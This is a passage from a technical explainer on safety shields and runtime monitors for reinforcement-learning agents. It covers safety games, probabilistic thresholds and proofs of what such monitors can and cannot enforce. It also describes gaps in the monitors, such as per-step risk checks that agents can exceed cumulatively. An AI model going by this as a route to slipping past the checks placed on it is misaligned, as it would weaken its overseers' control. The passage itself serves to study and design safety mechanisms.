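*D*ₖ₊₁ = *D*ₖ together with every state in which, for each action of the agent, some response of the environment leads into *D*ₖ

The algorithm repeats the second line until a round adds no new states, which is called reaching a *fixpoint*. This must happen because there are only finitely many states to add. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) explains that each round's set *D*ₖ contains the states from which the environment can force a failure within *k* steps.

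For the tank, the unsafe levels are 0 and 100. Round one marks the states in which the valve has to keep its setting and a single second could bring failure. These are a closed valve at 1 litre and an open valve at 98 or 99. Round two adds states in which the valve has to keep its setting for two more seconds, namely a closed valve at 2 litres and an open valve at 96 or 97. Round three adds nothing. Apart from outright failures, only nine states are dangerous, and the rest are recoverable:

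| Valve | Recoverable levels (litres) |
|---|---|
| Closed, free to open | 1 to 99 |
| Closed, one more second to hold | 2 to 99 |
| Closed, two more seconds to hold | 3 to 99 |
| Open, free to close | 1 to 99 |
| Open, one more second to hold | 1 to 97 |
| Open, two more seconds to hold | 1 to 95 |

The shield allows an action only if every possible response of the environment leads to a recoverable state. Opening the valve at 93 litres passes this test. In the worst case, the level rises to 95, 97 and then 99 litres, and the agent can then close the valve again. At 94 litres, the same three seconds could bring the level to 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

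Closing the valve at 4 litres leaves at least 1 litre after three seconds. At 3 litres, the tank could run dry before the valve can open again, so the shield forbids closing it at 3 litres or below. An open valve can stay open, so only closing it would put the tank in danger.

A valve that is already open may stay open up to 97 litres, and a closed one may stay closed down to 2. A wrapper that checked only one second ahead would wrongly allow the agent to open the valve at 97 litres, since the level could reach no more than 99 in the next second. A second later, the tank could overflow with the valve still locked open.

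### Pre-shields and post-shields

In each state, the shield allows a set of actions called the *admitted set*. Engineers can connect the shield to the agent in two ways. A *pre-shield* gives the agent the admitted set before each decision, and the agent chooses from it. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is outside the admitted set. With the valve open at 3 litres, a pre-shield offers only "open", while a post-shield changes the action to "open" if the agent chooses "close".

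Some learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a pre-shield easy to add. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, and with a finished policy that was trained without a shield. The agent doesn't need any information about the shield.

A post-shield needs a rule for choosing the replacement action. In the basic construction, the replacement is any fixed safe action. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lists other options, such as always braking or taking the safe action that the agent expects to bring the most reward.

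The difference between a pre-shield and a post-shield is mainly practical, since either can be turned into the other. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) obtains a pre-shield by collecting all the choices that a post-shield would leave unchanged, and obtains a post-shield by adding a replacement rule to a pre-shield.

### Why the shield is safe and forbids no more than it must

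The correctness proof applies the argument about the car and the cliff to the tank. An agent that takes only safe actions never leaves the recoverable states, and it always has a safe action because the algorithm marks any state without one as dangerous.

This proof assumes that the abstraction covers everything the real environment does. Alshiekh and colleagues show that the specification can be violated only after the environment does something the abstraction rules out.

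The shield also provably interferes as little as possible. If it forbids an action, the environment must have a way to force a violation after that action, using only moves that the abstraction allows. An environment that picks its moves at random from all those the abstraction allows is consistent with everything the shield has observed so far. With some probability, its moves will be the ones that force the violation, whatever the agent does later. A shield that allowed the action would therefore be unsafe in at least one environment that fits the abstraction.

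Because the specification is a safety property, finitely many random moves are enough to cause the violation, so they have a positive probability of doing so. The proof also assumes that the shield has no information about the environment beyond the abstraction and its observations. Suppose people never drew more than half a litre per second from the tank. Closing the valve at 3 litres would then be harmless, since at least 1.5 litres would remain after three seconds. The shield would still forbid it, because the abstraction allows an outflow of 1 litre per second. "Minimal" interference therefore means the least possible under this abstraction, and a more precise one might let the agent do more.

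A shield for absolute safety can be both safe and maximally permissive. Heck and colleagues state the theorem for an MDP and a safety threshold of zero, where the threshold is the highest probability the specification accepts for reaching a bad state. The shield makes every policy safe and never alters one that was already safe. Any action it forbids leads, with positive probability, to a state from which some risk of failure is unavoidable, so a policy that takes that action was already unsafe. The two guarantees can conflict once the threshold is above zero.

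*Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games* (2012) gives the corresponding argument for games. A strategy wins exactly when it can never leave the recoverable set, so every winning strategy that depends only on the current state must choose from the actions that keep the game in that set.

This doesn't extend to every kind of requirement. In *Permissive strategies*, Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz found that games that can also express liveness properties may have no winning strategy that includes the behaviour of all the others. For example, a car that must eventually reach the car park can wait for any finite time first, but a strategy that allowed all of these waits would also allow the car to wait forever.

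### A theorem prover instead of a game

Fulton and Platzer independently reached a similar design in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*. They describe the environment with differential equations and prove a controller safe with KeYmaera X, a program for constructing and checking mathematical proofs. The controller allows several choices. In their model of one car following another, the following car may always widen the gap, but it may close the gap only if a formula shows that enough distance remains. A companion method, ModelPlex, turns the verified model into an arithmetic check that runs before each action, and the learning agent can choose any action that passes.

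The proof uses a *loop invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every control cycle preserves. It plays the same role as the recoverable set in the game. With this method, the model can use continuous positions and speeds without rounding them, but an engineer has to supply the safe control choices that the game algorithm would find automatically, and the resulting check may block some actions unnecessarily.

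Fulton and Platzer compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in a simulation. After 100,000 training steps, they ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting states. The ordinary policy crashed from 10,492 of them, while the policy trained under the check never crashed. It followed the lead car steadily from only 473 starting states, though, and in all other runs it fell too far behind the car. As with the game, the safety theorem assumes that the model is accurate.

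### How far the method scales

According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), the time to solve the game grows in proportion to the number of states multiplied by the number of actions, and the resulting rule depends only on the current state of the game. The tank's shield took less than a second to compute. Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield in two seconds for a robot on a grid of 81 squares with walls and bombs, and in 0.6 seconds for a robot that had to avoid a moving opponent on 135 squares.

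The game is hard to scale because it grows as quickly as the grids in reachability analysis. If three tanks shared a water supply and the shield had to consider them together, the 600 combinations of valve and level would become 216 million. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, but warn that real applications may need far more.

Engineers can keep the game small by leaving out everything that doesn't affect safety. Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent that plays Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent's neural network receives images of the screen, but the shield uses only the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers, so a larger network would not make the shield harder to compute.

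Simplifying the model too far makes the shield more restrictive. In the water tank example, recording the level only in bands of ten litres would cut the 600 combinations to 60. But the model would not record where in a band the level is, so in the model each second with the valve open could raise the level by a whole band. The shield would have to forbid opening the valve from 70 litres upwards, instead of from 94, and forbid closing it below 30 litres.

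### Generating the model automatically

Writing the model is often the hardest part for people who train agents, because they have to use a specialised language and judge what can safely be left out. Pranger and Könighofer built two tools to make this easier. TempestPy computes shields and connects them to standard reinforcement-learning software in Python. MiniGridSafe provides simple grid worlds for training, with features such as slippery tiles and hostile agents, and generates the shield's model from the same definition as the training environment.

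In MiniGridSafe, the user calls one function to write the model, another to compute the shield and a third to attach the shield to the agent. In other environments, the user has to write the model by hand, along with a function that matches each observation to a state of the model. MiniGridSafe doesn't need that function because the environment and the model describe the same grid.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent that patrolled a fixed route. The shield was computed as if the opponent might move in the worst possible way. With a shield that allowed no risk, the agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the opponent. Without a shield, the agent was still getting caught at the end of training.

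The automatic match is between the model and a simulated grid, so an engineer who wanted to shield a robot in a real building would still have to write an abstraction and check that it covers what the robot might meet there. TempestPy also lists every state of the model individually, which limits it to small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer plan to replace the list with a symbolic representation, which can describe many states at once.

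## Which parts of the agent's behaviour does a shield leave unguaranteed?

If a shield's model is right, the shield guarantees that the agent never breaks the rules in the specification, but not that the agent does anything useful. Suppose a learned policy flies a delivery drone and a shield keeps the drone away from buildings. The drone could satisfy the specification without delivering any parcels, by hovering over its base and landing only to recharge.

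Engineers could try to add delivery to the specification, but whether a wrapper can enforce it depends on what the wrapper can do to the agent's actions.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* studies the simplest kind of enforcement, in which a monitor watches a program step by step and halts it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and operating system access controls work this way. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

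The proof follows from what the monitor can observe. It observes only one run of the program, so whether a run satisfies the rule must depend on that run alone. That excludes a ban on leaking secrets, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. The monitor also cannot observe future steps, so if the run so far breaks the rule, it has to halt the program even if later steps would bring the run back into compliance, because the program might stop before taking them. Finally, the monitor can reject a run only after a finite number of steps. A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

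Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else until they have served the customer. But it cannot make the seller provide the service, because a seller who stops acting, like the hovering drone, has not yet taken a forbidden step.

A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce some safety properties either. For example, it cannot enforce a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds, because time keeps passing after the program halts. It can enforce the rule if the limit is a number of program steps. Halting also fails for a drone in flight, which will fall if its software stops, so a shield has to replace the drone's unsafe actions instead.

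### Monitors that hold actions back

Schneider also considered letting the program replace a forbidden step with an acceptable one, and concluded that this would not enlarge the set of enforceable rules. A monitor can enforce more rules if it can withhold a series of actions and release them later. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that such a monitor can enforce every safety property and some liveness properties.

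One example is the rule that a program that takes any action must eventually record an audit. The monitor withholds each action but reports to the program that it has gone through. When the program records the audit, the monitor releases everything it has withheld. If the program never records one, none of its actions take effect, and the rule is satisfied because nothing has happened. The monitor therefore guarantees that no action takes effect without an audit, but not that the program will record one.

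The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do. At the end of each such prefix, the monitor can release the actions it is holding. The rule that every opened file must eventually be closed is not a renewal property. A program might open file 1, open file 2, close file 1, open file 3, close file 2 and so on forever. It closes every file, but at least one is always open after the first step, so the monitor would never reach a valid point to release the actions.

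Withholding also works only for actions that can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. It also cannot withhold a drone's movements until the parcel has arrived. The extra power that a monitor gains from withholding actions is therefore useful for database transactions but not for flying a drone.

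### Getting the drone to deliver

The simplest remedy is a deadline, such as 30 minutes, which turns delivery into a safety property that engineers can include in the safety game. The shield then lets the drone linger only while it can still arrive in time. This fails if the worst wind in the model can keep the drone away for 30 minutes, because the drone then has no recoverable state to start from.

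Without a deadline, a shield can still keep delivery possible. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a shield that stops a drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination. If every action uses charge and the drone cannot recharge, the battery acts as a deadline, and the drone eventually has to deliver. A drone that can recharge can keep returning to its base forever without delivering.

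Könighofer and colleagues say that preventing such dead ends can be enough under certain assumptions about the agent. One is that the agent is *ε-greedy*, meaning that it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. Suppose ε is 0.1, the drone has at most five allowed actions, and the customer is never more than three moves away. Each correct move then has a probability of at least 0.1/5 = 0.02, so the drone completes the delivery within any three steps with a probability of at least 0.02³, or 1 in 125,000. If the drone keeps moving forever, it will deliver with probability 1.

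This guarantee is weak because, at one step per second, it only limits the average wait to about four days. A well-trained agent would normally be much quicker, but nobody has verified its training. The guarantee also no longer holds if the engineers turn off random exploration when training ends.

If the engineers can't make an assumption like this, the shield has to force the drone to deliver at some point, and it is hard to say when. However long the shield waits, the agent might have delivered on its own a little later. Könighofer and colleagues mention as one possible answer quantitative methods, which assign one penalty to violating the property and another to interfering with the agent.

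For example, suppose each minute of delay adds 1 penalty point, taking control adds 20, and the shield delivers the parcel immediately once it takes control. A shield that takes over after 20 minutes then accumulates at most 40 points. Its total is never more than twice that of the best decision made with full knowledge of what the agent was going to do. The penalties determine how long the agent may delay, so engineers have to be able to justify them. The shield also needs a verified way to deliver the parcel, which may be much harder to develop than a verified way to avoid buildings.

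### When learning still converges

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms have been proven to *converge*, meaning that with enough experience they find the best policy for any MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues show that these proofs still apply when the agent trains behind a shield.

The argument treats the shield as part of the environment, which gives a new MDP called the *product*. Each state of the product combines an environment state with a shield state. Under a pre-shield, the product lacks the forbidden actions. Under a post-shield, a forbidden action has the same transitions as the action that replaces it. Either way the product is an ordinary MDP, so an algorithm that converges on every MDP converges on this one.

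The agent must observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the water tank described earlier, the shield lets the agent close the valve at 40 litres if the valve has been open for three seconds, but overrules the action if the valve opened a second ago. To an agent that sees only the water level and the valve's position, these situations look the same, so the same action would seem to work only sometimes. The agent needs no extra information if the shield has no memory, as when the only rule is to keep a car away from a cliff.

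The shield must also correct actions in the same way throughout training. It may pick replacements at random, but only with fixed probabilities. Otherwise an action's consequences change over time, and the product is no longer an MDP. Some natural designs break this condition. A post-shield may choose the safe action that the agent currently expects to bring the most reward, but those expectations change as the agent learns. Könighofer and colleagues also suggest relaxing a shield's safety threshold as the agent improves, and the convergence argument doesn't apply while the threshold is changing. It also doesn't apply to shields that engineers recompute as new data arrive.

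Even when all the conditions hold, the algorithm converges to the best policy for the shielded environment. This policy may earn less reward than the best safe policy if the shield's model is too cautious, and it may be unsafe without the shield.

### Who gets the reward for a corrected action

Suppose the car is so close to the cliff that it has to brake. The agent proposes accelerating, the post-shield brakes instead, and the reward is 2. The training algorithm must then credit that reward to either accelerating or braking.

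Alshiekh and colleagues always credit braking, since that is what the car did. They consider two ways to treat the rejected proposal:

- The agent receives a punishment for it, say −1. It learns to prefer braking in this state, without ever having gone over the cliff.
- The agent receives the same reward of 2. It then rates accelerating and braking equally, and has no reason to stop proposing to accelerate.

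With the shield on, the equal rating does no harm, because both proposals result in braking. If someone switched the shield off and the agent broke ties at random, it would accelerate towards the cliff half the time.

A third method assigns the reward only to the executed action, not the proposed one. Könighofer and colleagues recommend this because otherwise the agent links its own choice to a result that another action produced. But then the agent's estimate for accelerating never changes. If it started at 5, the agent will keep proposing to accelerate, and the shield will keep braking. The estimate can also stay unchanged with a pre-shield, because the agent is never offered the unsafe action and so gets no evidence about it.

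Punishing unsafe proposals makes them less likely, but Alshiekh and colleagues stress that it cannot guarantee that the final policy makes none. The agent may never have tried a particular unsafe action in a particular state, and so never been punished for it. With all these methods, the shield has to stay on after training, and good behaviour behind it is not evidence that the agent has learned to be safe.

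Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that the best method depends on the learning algorithm. *On-policy* algorithms learn from actions that their current policy chose, so crediting the shield's replacement action can mislead them. Crediting replacements works better with *off-policy* algorithms, which can learn from actions chosen in other ways.

### Corrections that hide how bad a proposal was

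A filter that makes the smallest safe correction also leaves the agent unable to tell a slightly unsafe proposal from a reckless one. In the earlier control-barrier example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 35 metres from the edge, had to brake at 4 metres per second squared or harder. If the agent proposes braking at 3, holding its speed or accelerating at 3, the filter changes each proposal to braking at 4, so all three bring the same reward.

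*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing* and compares its effects on two ways of training. In the first, the filter is part of the environment, and a second network, called the critic, has to learn from experience how proposals affect future reward. In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy, and the algorithm calculates how a small change in the proposal would change the filter's output. For the three proposals above, a small change doesn't affect the output, so the algorithm gets no indication of which way to adjust them.

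Under mild assumptions, the best achievable reward is the same in both designs, but in experiments aliasing did more damage when the filter was part of the policy. The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. In the car example the corrections are 1, 4 and 7, so the penalty again gives the agent a reason to move towards the safe range. With suitable remedies such as this, training with the filter inside the policy matched or beat the alternative in a range of environments.

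### Masking, replacing and projecting

Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways of keeping an agent to safe actions. *Masking* is what a pre-shield does. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which may be random or come from a fallback. *Projection* changes an unsafe action to the closest safe one. They tested all three with five learning algorithms on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions.

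Every method kept the system safe, and replacement, the simplest, performed best on average. This may be because of how it affects exploration. A random replacement can fall anywhere in the safe range, whereas projection moves every unsafe proposal to the boundary of that range, so the agent tries boundary actions far more often than others.

The result is weaker evidence against masking, because no method existed for masking continuous actions and Krasowski and colleagues had to devise a simple one. The range their method allows must have the same centre as the full range. Suppose the car's acceleration can vary from −8 to 3 and the safe range is −8 to 0. The centre of the full range is −2.5, so the method could allow at most −5 to 0, and the agent could no longer brake fully. Masking a short list of separate actions doesn't have this problem.

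In these experiments, penalising the agent whenever the safety check intervened improved training. Alshiekh and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment where a robot had to visit two regions of a 15-by-9 grid while avoiding a moving opponent. Only one of four shielded agents found the best route. It proposed three ranked actions at each step and received no penalty for unsafe ones. The penalised agents settled on worse routes. A penalty changes the reward that the agent is trying to maximise, so it may discourage the agent from taking good routes that pass close to danger. Engineers therefore have to test penalties on their own task.

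### Do shields slow learning down?

Shielded agents learned faster in most of the published grid-world experiments, but there are good reasons to expect shields to hinder learning. Könighofer and colleagues warn that visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task, that a restrictive shield may keep it from finding the best policy, and that a post-shield's corrections can disrupt learning.

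Könighofer and colleagues tested a shield on a simple task in which a drone had to deliver a package while avoiding buildings and a second drone. They computed the shield as if the second drone were trying to cause a collision, and averaged the results over five training runs. The agent without a shield eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward to the shielded agent, which never collided and needed only a fraction of the training time. Avoiding the other drone was the hard part of the task, and the shield handled it from the start.

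A second demonstration had no other drone, but wind pushed the drone off course with a probability of 5 percent. Könighofer and colleagues compared an unshielded agent with three shields, which allowed a collision risk of 0, 3 or 5 percent over the next 20 steps. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions. The agent also learned faster and earned higher rewards with the 3 and 5 percent shields than with no shield or the zero-risk shield. Those two shields still let the drone fly between two buildings, only slightly further from the walls than on the unshielded agent's risky route. The zero-risk shield forced it to fly around the buildings, which lowered its final reward. How a shield affects the agent's performance therefore depends heavily on how strict the shield is.

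Alshiekh and colleagues also report faster learning for the water tank and for a simulated car driving around a block. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations but did not change the speed of learning. Ranked lists can speed up learning further, because the agent learns about several actions from one step. If all three actions on a list are unsafe, the agent can update its estimates for those three and for the action the shield chose.

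An agent trained without a shield doesn't reliably learn to be safe, even when it loses reward for every accident. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross slippery ground beside lava, where each slip had a probability of 0.1. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into the lava. The unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. Agents behind shields with thresholds of 1 percent and 0.1 percent earned high rewards early on and rarely fell in.

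All these tasks are small simulations, and for most of them the designers could write an accurate model. The results show that a good shield can speed up learning when avoiding danger is a large part of the task, but not how often engineers can build such a shield for a complex machine.

### Shielding whole manoeuvres

A shield needs a model to look far ahead. *Probabilistic logic shielding* avoids this by checking only the next step or a few steps. It uses logical rules to calculate the probability that each action is safe, multiplies the agent's probability of choosing the action by this probability, and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to *options*, which are ready-made sequences of actions such as "drive left to the next intersection".

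The probability that an option *o* stays safe from state *s* to its end is

*P*(*s*, *o*) = average of *p* × [*β* + (1 − *β*) × *P*(*s*′, *o*)]

Here *p* is the probability that the next action is safe, *s*′ is the state it leads to, and *β* is the probability that the option ends there. The average is over all possible next actions and states. If an option takes 30 steps and each is safe with probability 0.99, the whole option is safe with probability 0.74. Calculating the average exactly would take a model of the environment, so Ascari and colleagues train a neural network to estimate *P* from observed steps.

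The method was tested in a simulated city where a car had to reach a goal without hitting pedestrians, with results averaged over ten training runs. On a 23-by-23 map, the car repeated its previous action with probability 0.3 instead of obeying the agent, so an agent that waits until a pedestrian is in the next square may be unable to stop. Shielding options cut violations by 75 percent compared with shielding single steps, or by 98 percent if the safety network was trained in advance.

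On a 43-by-43 map, the safe route required a long detour, and the agent with single-step shielding never learned to reach the goal. An agent that used options without a shield did learn to reach it, so the options seem to explain much of that success. Adding the shield reduced this agent's violations by 87 percent, and training the safety network in advance brought them close to zero.

This method doesn't give the guarantee that the shields described earlier do. Ascari and colleagues prove that the formula has exactly one solution if every option ends within a fixed number of steps, but not that the neural network finds it. The experiments used correct rules, noise-free sensors and options designed by hand. Because the shield rescales the probabilities, it never rules out every option. If the only two available are safe with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and the agent favours them equally,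 the shield chooses the safer one two thirds of the time, though both are almost certain to end in a violation.

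## Can a shield cap the probability of harm and still allow every safe policy?

A shield can guarantee safety absolutely only if the agent starts in a state from which it can always avoid disaster. Many systems have no such state. A delivery drone cannot rule out a collision, because other aircraft may fly erratically and its own sensors and motors occasionally fail. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a model without such failures is too optimistic, while one in which every sensor always fails is too pessimistic to be useful. The usual compromise is to give each failure a probability and set a threshold for the total risk.

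The engineer usually has to apply the threshold to a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery, because small risks add up. A drone with an unavoidable 0.1 percent chance of crashing each minute has a 63 percent chance of crashing within 1,000 minutes, and if it flew forever it would crash with probability 1.

Heck and colleagues proved that, in general, no shield can both keep the total risk below the threshold and never interfere with a policy whose total risk is already below it. Engineers can build a shield that does either one alone.

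### The least achievable risk

Probabilistic shields start from the lowest probability of reaching a bad state that any policy could achieve. For a state *s* with *h* steps to go, this *least achievable risk* is

*L*ₕ(*s*) = minₐ Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × *L*ₕ₋₁(*s*′)

Here *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. *L* is 1 in a bad state, and 0 in any other state when no steps remain. A computer calculates *L* backwards from the last step, in time proportional to the number of states, actions and steps.

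Suppose a drone is flying north past a building, and the wind will push it into the wall with probability 0.05. If it gets past, the least achievable risk from there is 0.02. Flying north therefore has a least achievable risk of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069. If the only other action is turning back, and its least achievable risk is 0.03, then *L* for the current state is 0.03.

The simplest probabilistic shield allows an action if the lowest achievable risk after that action is no higher than the threshold. This resembles the rule for absolute safety, but it doesn't keep the total risk below the threshold.

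### Small risks that add up

An example from Heck and colleagues, restated here for a drone, shows why. The drone flies three legs with a threshold of 0.2. On each of the first two, it can take a shortcut with a 10 percent risk of a crash or a detour with no risk. The third leg has a 10 percent risk whatever the drone does.

If the drone takes the first shortcut and is careful afterwards, its total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the shield allows the shortcut. If the drone survives, the same calculation applies on the second leg, so the shield allows that shortcut too. Taking both gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is over the threshold. With ten such legs, the shield would allow all ten shortcuts, and the total risk would be 69 percent. At each step, the rule assumes the agent will be careful later, but nothing enforces this.

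Könighofer and colleagues describe the same problem with a similar thought experiment and still prefer this rule. The alternative is to refuse an action because of risks the agent took earlier, even if nothing went wrong, and they say such methods tend to be overcautious and hard to compute. After a successful first shortcut, the danger of that shortcut is over, and the risk still ahead is below the threshold even with a second one. But an operator who sends out 1,000 drones under this rule may lose about 271 of them, although the threshold was meant to limit expected losses to 200. The thresholds of 3 and 5 percent in the windy delivery task described earlier also limited the risk ahead at each step, not the total risk of a flight.

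Many published shields use a relative limit instead. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced the *δ-shield*, which compares each action with the safest one available. It allows action *a* if

*δ* × *L*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *L*(*s*)

where *L*(*s*, *a*) is the least achievable risk after the action and *δ* is a number from 0 to 1. At *δ* = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at *δ* = 0 it allows everything. A relative limit has the advantage that the shield always allows at least one action, even in a state where every action is dangerous. The shield is stored as a table of risks, so engineers can change *δ* while the agent is running.

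Jansen and colleagues tested the design on the video game Pac-Man and on robots in a warehouse. They estimated the probabilities of the opponents' moves by observing the opponents in small training environments. The shielded agents broke the safety rules less often than unshielded ones, performed better and needed far fewer rounds of training.

These are good practical results, but a δ-shield doesn't enforce a threshold either. On each of the drone's first two legs, the least achievable risk is 0.19 with the shortcut and 0.1 with the detour. The shield therefore allows both shortcuts if *δ* is at most 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, and neither if *δ* is higher. No value of *δ* allows one shortcut and blocks the other, although a drone that takes only one stays within the threshold.

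Later designs still have this weakness. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does not account for past risk, to keep the computation manageable. The agent may therefore reach a state where no action meets the limit, and the shield then allows only actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one.

### Why no shield can do both

Having the shield record the risks the agent has taken fixes the problem for the three-leg flight, but not for cases where chance can affect which path the agent takes.

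Heck and colleagues prove this with a model of five states and a threshold of 0.5. From the start state, the system moves to a left state or a right state with equal probability. In each of them, the agent chooses a careful action, which leads to a good final state, or a reckless one, which leads to the bad state. Leaving aside policies that choose at random, there are four:

| Choice on the left | Choice on the right | Total risk | Within the threshold? |
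|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0 | Yes |
| Reckless | Careful | 0.5 | Yes |
| Careful | Reckless | 0.5 | Yes |
| Reckless | Reckless | 1 | No |

Suppose a shield keeps every policy within the threshold and never alters a policy that is already within it. If it runs on the policy that is reckless on both sides, it must change at least one of the two reckless choices.

- If it changes the choice on the left, attach it instead to the policy that is reckless on the left and careful on the right. When the system goes left, the shield receives exactly the same information as before, so it makes the same change. But this policy was within the threshold, so the shield should have left it alone.
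- If it leaves the choice on the left alone, it must change the one on the right, because otherwise the total risk would be 1. Now attach it to the policy that is careful on the left and reckless on the right. When the system goes right, the shield again has the same information as before and makes the same change, although this policy was also within the threshold.

Both cases contradict the assumption, so no such shield exists.

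The same argument works for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 if the probabilities of the first step are adjusted. For a threshold of 0.1, the first step could lead to each side with probability 0.05, directly to the bad state with probability 0.05, and otherwise to the good state. One reckless choice then brings the total risk to exactly 0.1, and two bring it to 0.15.

The shield lacks information about the policy. More computing power or a better model would not help, because the model in the proof is already small and exact. The threshold applies to the average over all possible runs, but the shield observes only one. On the left, it cannot determine what the agent would have done on the right. An engineer who knew the whole policy could calculate its total risk in advance, but a learned policy is usually too complex for that.

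The conflict disappears when the threshold is zero, because each side must then be safe on its own and the correct choice on the left side doesn't depend on the right side. The theorem also doesn't imply that the conflict arises in every system. In the three-leg flight, the only alternative to continuing is a crash, so the shield needs only a record of past choices.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

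A shield can still give one of the two guarantees in full if it makes an assumption about the paths it doesn't observe. Heck and colleagues' *optimistic shield* assumes the agent would have been as careful as possible on all of those paths, while their *pessimistic shield* assumes it would have been as reckless as possible.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total called the *incurred risk*:

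incurred risk = Σₖ Prₖ × [*L*(*s*ₖ, *d*ₖ) − *L*(*s*ₖ)]

The sum covers every step so far, including the choice the agent now proposes. *d*ₖ is the agent's choice at step *k*, which may be a random mixture of actions. The bracket is how much that choice raised the least achievable risk. Prₖ is the probability of reaching step *k* along this path, given the agent's earlier choices. The shield allows the proposed choice if the total is at most the threshold minus the least achievable risk at the start. Otherwise, it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

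For the three-leg flight, the limit is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Heck and colleagues calculate the risk when the agent tosses a fair coin between the shortcut and the detour on the first leg. The least achievable risk is then 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145. The incurred risk is 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045, which is below the limit, so the shield allows the coin toss.

An agent that always takes the shortcut incurs a risk of 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09 on the first leg, which the shield also allows. Another shortcut on the second leg would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and bring the total to 0.171, so the shield forces the detour. The drone's total risk is then 0.19, as the threshold requires.

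The pessimistic shield measures *incurred safety* instead, which is how much the agent's choices have reduced the greatest risk that any policy could cause:

incurred safety = Σₖ Prₖ × [*G*(*s*ₖ) − *G*(*s*ₖ, *d*ₖ)]

*G* is this greatest risk. It is 0.271 at the start of the flight, so the drone has to reduce it by 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 before the shield allows any choice other than the safest. The coin toss would reduce *G* by only 0.0405, so the shield blocks it and makes the drone take the detour. The detour reduces *G* by 0.081, to 0.19, which is enough for the shield to let the drone take the second shortcut.

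In the model with a left and a right side, the optimistic shield calculates on each side as if the agent would have been careful on the other, so it allows the reckless choice on both. A policy that is reckless on both sides therefore runs unchanged, with a total risk of 1. The pessimistic shield refuses the reckless choice on both sides, so it uses none of the permitted risk of 0.5.

The optimistic shield never alters a policy that is within the threshold. For safety, it guarantees only that, along any single path, some safe policy could have made the agent's choices so far. The pessimistic shield keeps every policy within the threshold, and it interferes only if some unsafe policy could have made the same choices so far. In general, δ-shields don't give even these weaker guarantees.

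### Saturated shields

The pessimistic shield is stricter than necessary. A shield for the same model could safely allow the reckless choice on the left if it always blocked that choice on the right, or the reverse. It could also allow the reckless choice with a probability of up to 0.3 on the left and up to 0.7 on the right.

Heck and colleagues call a shield *saturated* if every policy it allows stays within the threshold and allowing any other policy would make it unsafe. They prove that a saturated shield always exists, but a model can have many of them, which allow different policies. The specification gives no reason to prefer one over another, so choosing where the agent may take its permitted risk requires another criterion.

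One option, from Heck and colleagues, is to expand a shield using a log of the agent's past runs. Their algorithm starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and considers the logged choices one at a time. For each choice, it calculates the total risk of the most dangerous policy the shield would permit if that choice were added. If this risk is within the threshold, the algorithm permanently allows the choice; otherwise, it leaves the shield unchanged. As the log grows, the result approaches a saturated shield.

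Which choices the algorithm accepts depends on their order in the log. If a reckless choice on the left comes first, the algorithm accepts it and must then reject every reckless choice on the right. A useless choice early in the log can therefore leave too little allowed risk for a valuable one later.

The method also works without a log. The *online* version starts with the strictest shield, records what the agent proposes during an *episode* (one complete run of the task), and updates the shield when the episode ends. It therefore blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, even if allowing it would have been safe, but may allow it in later episodes.

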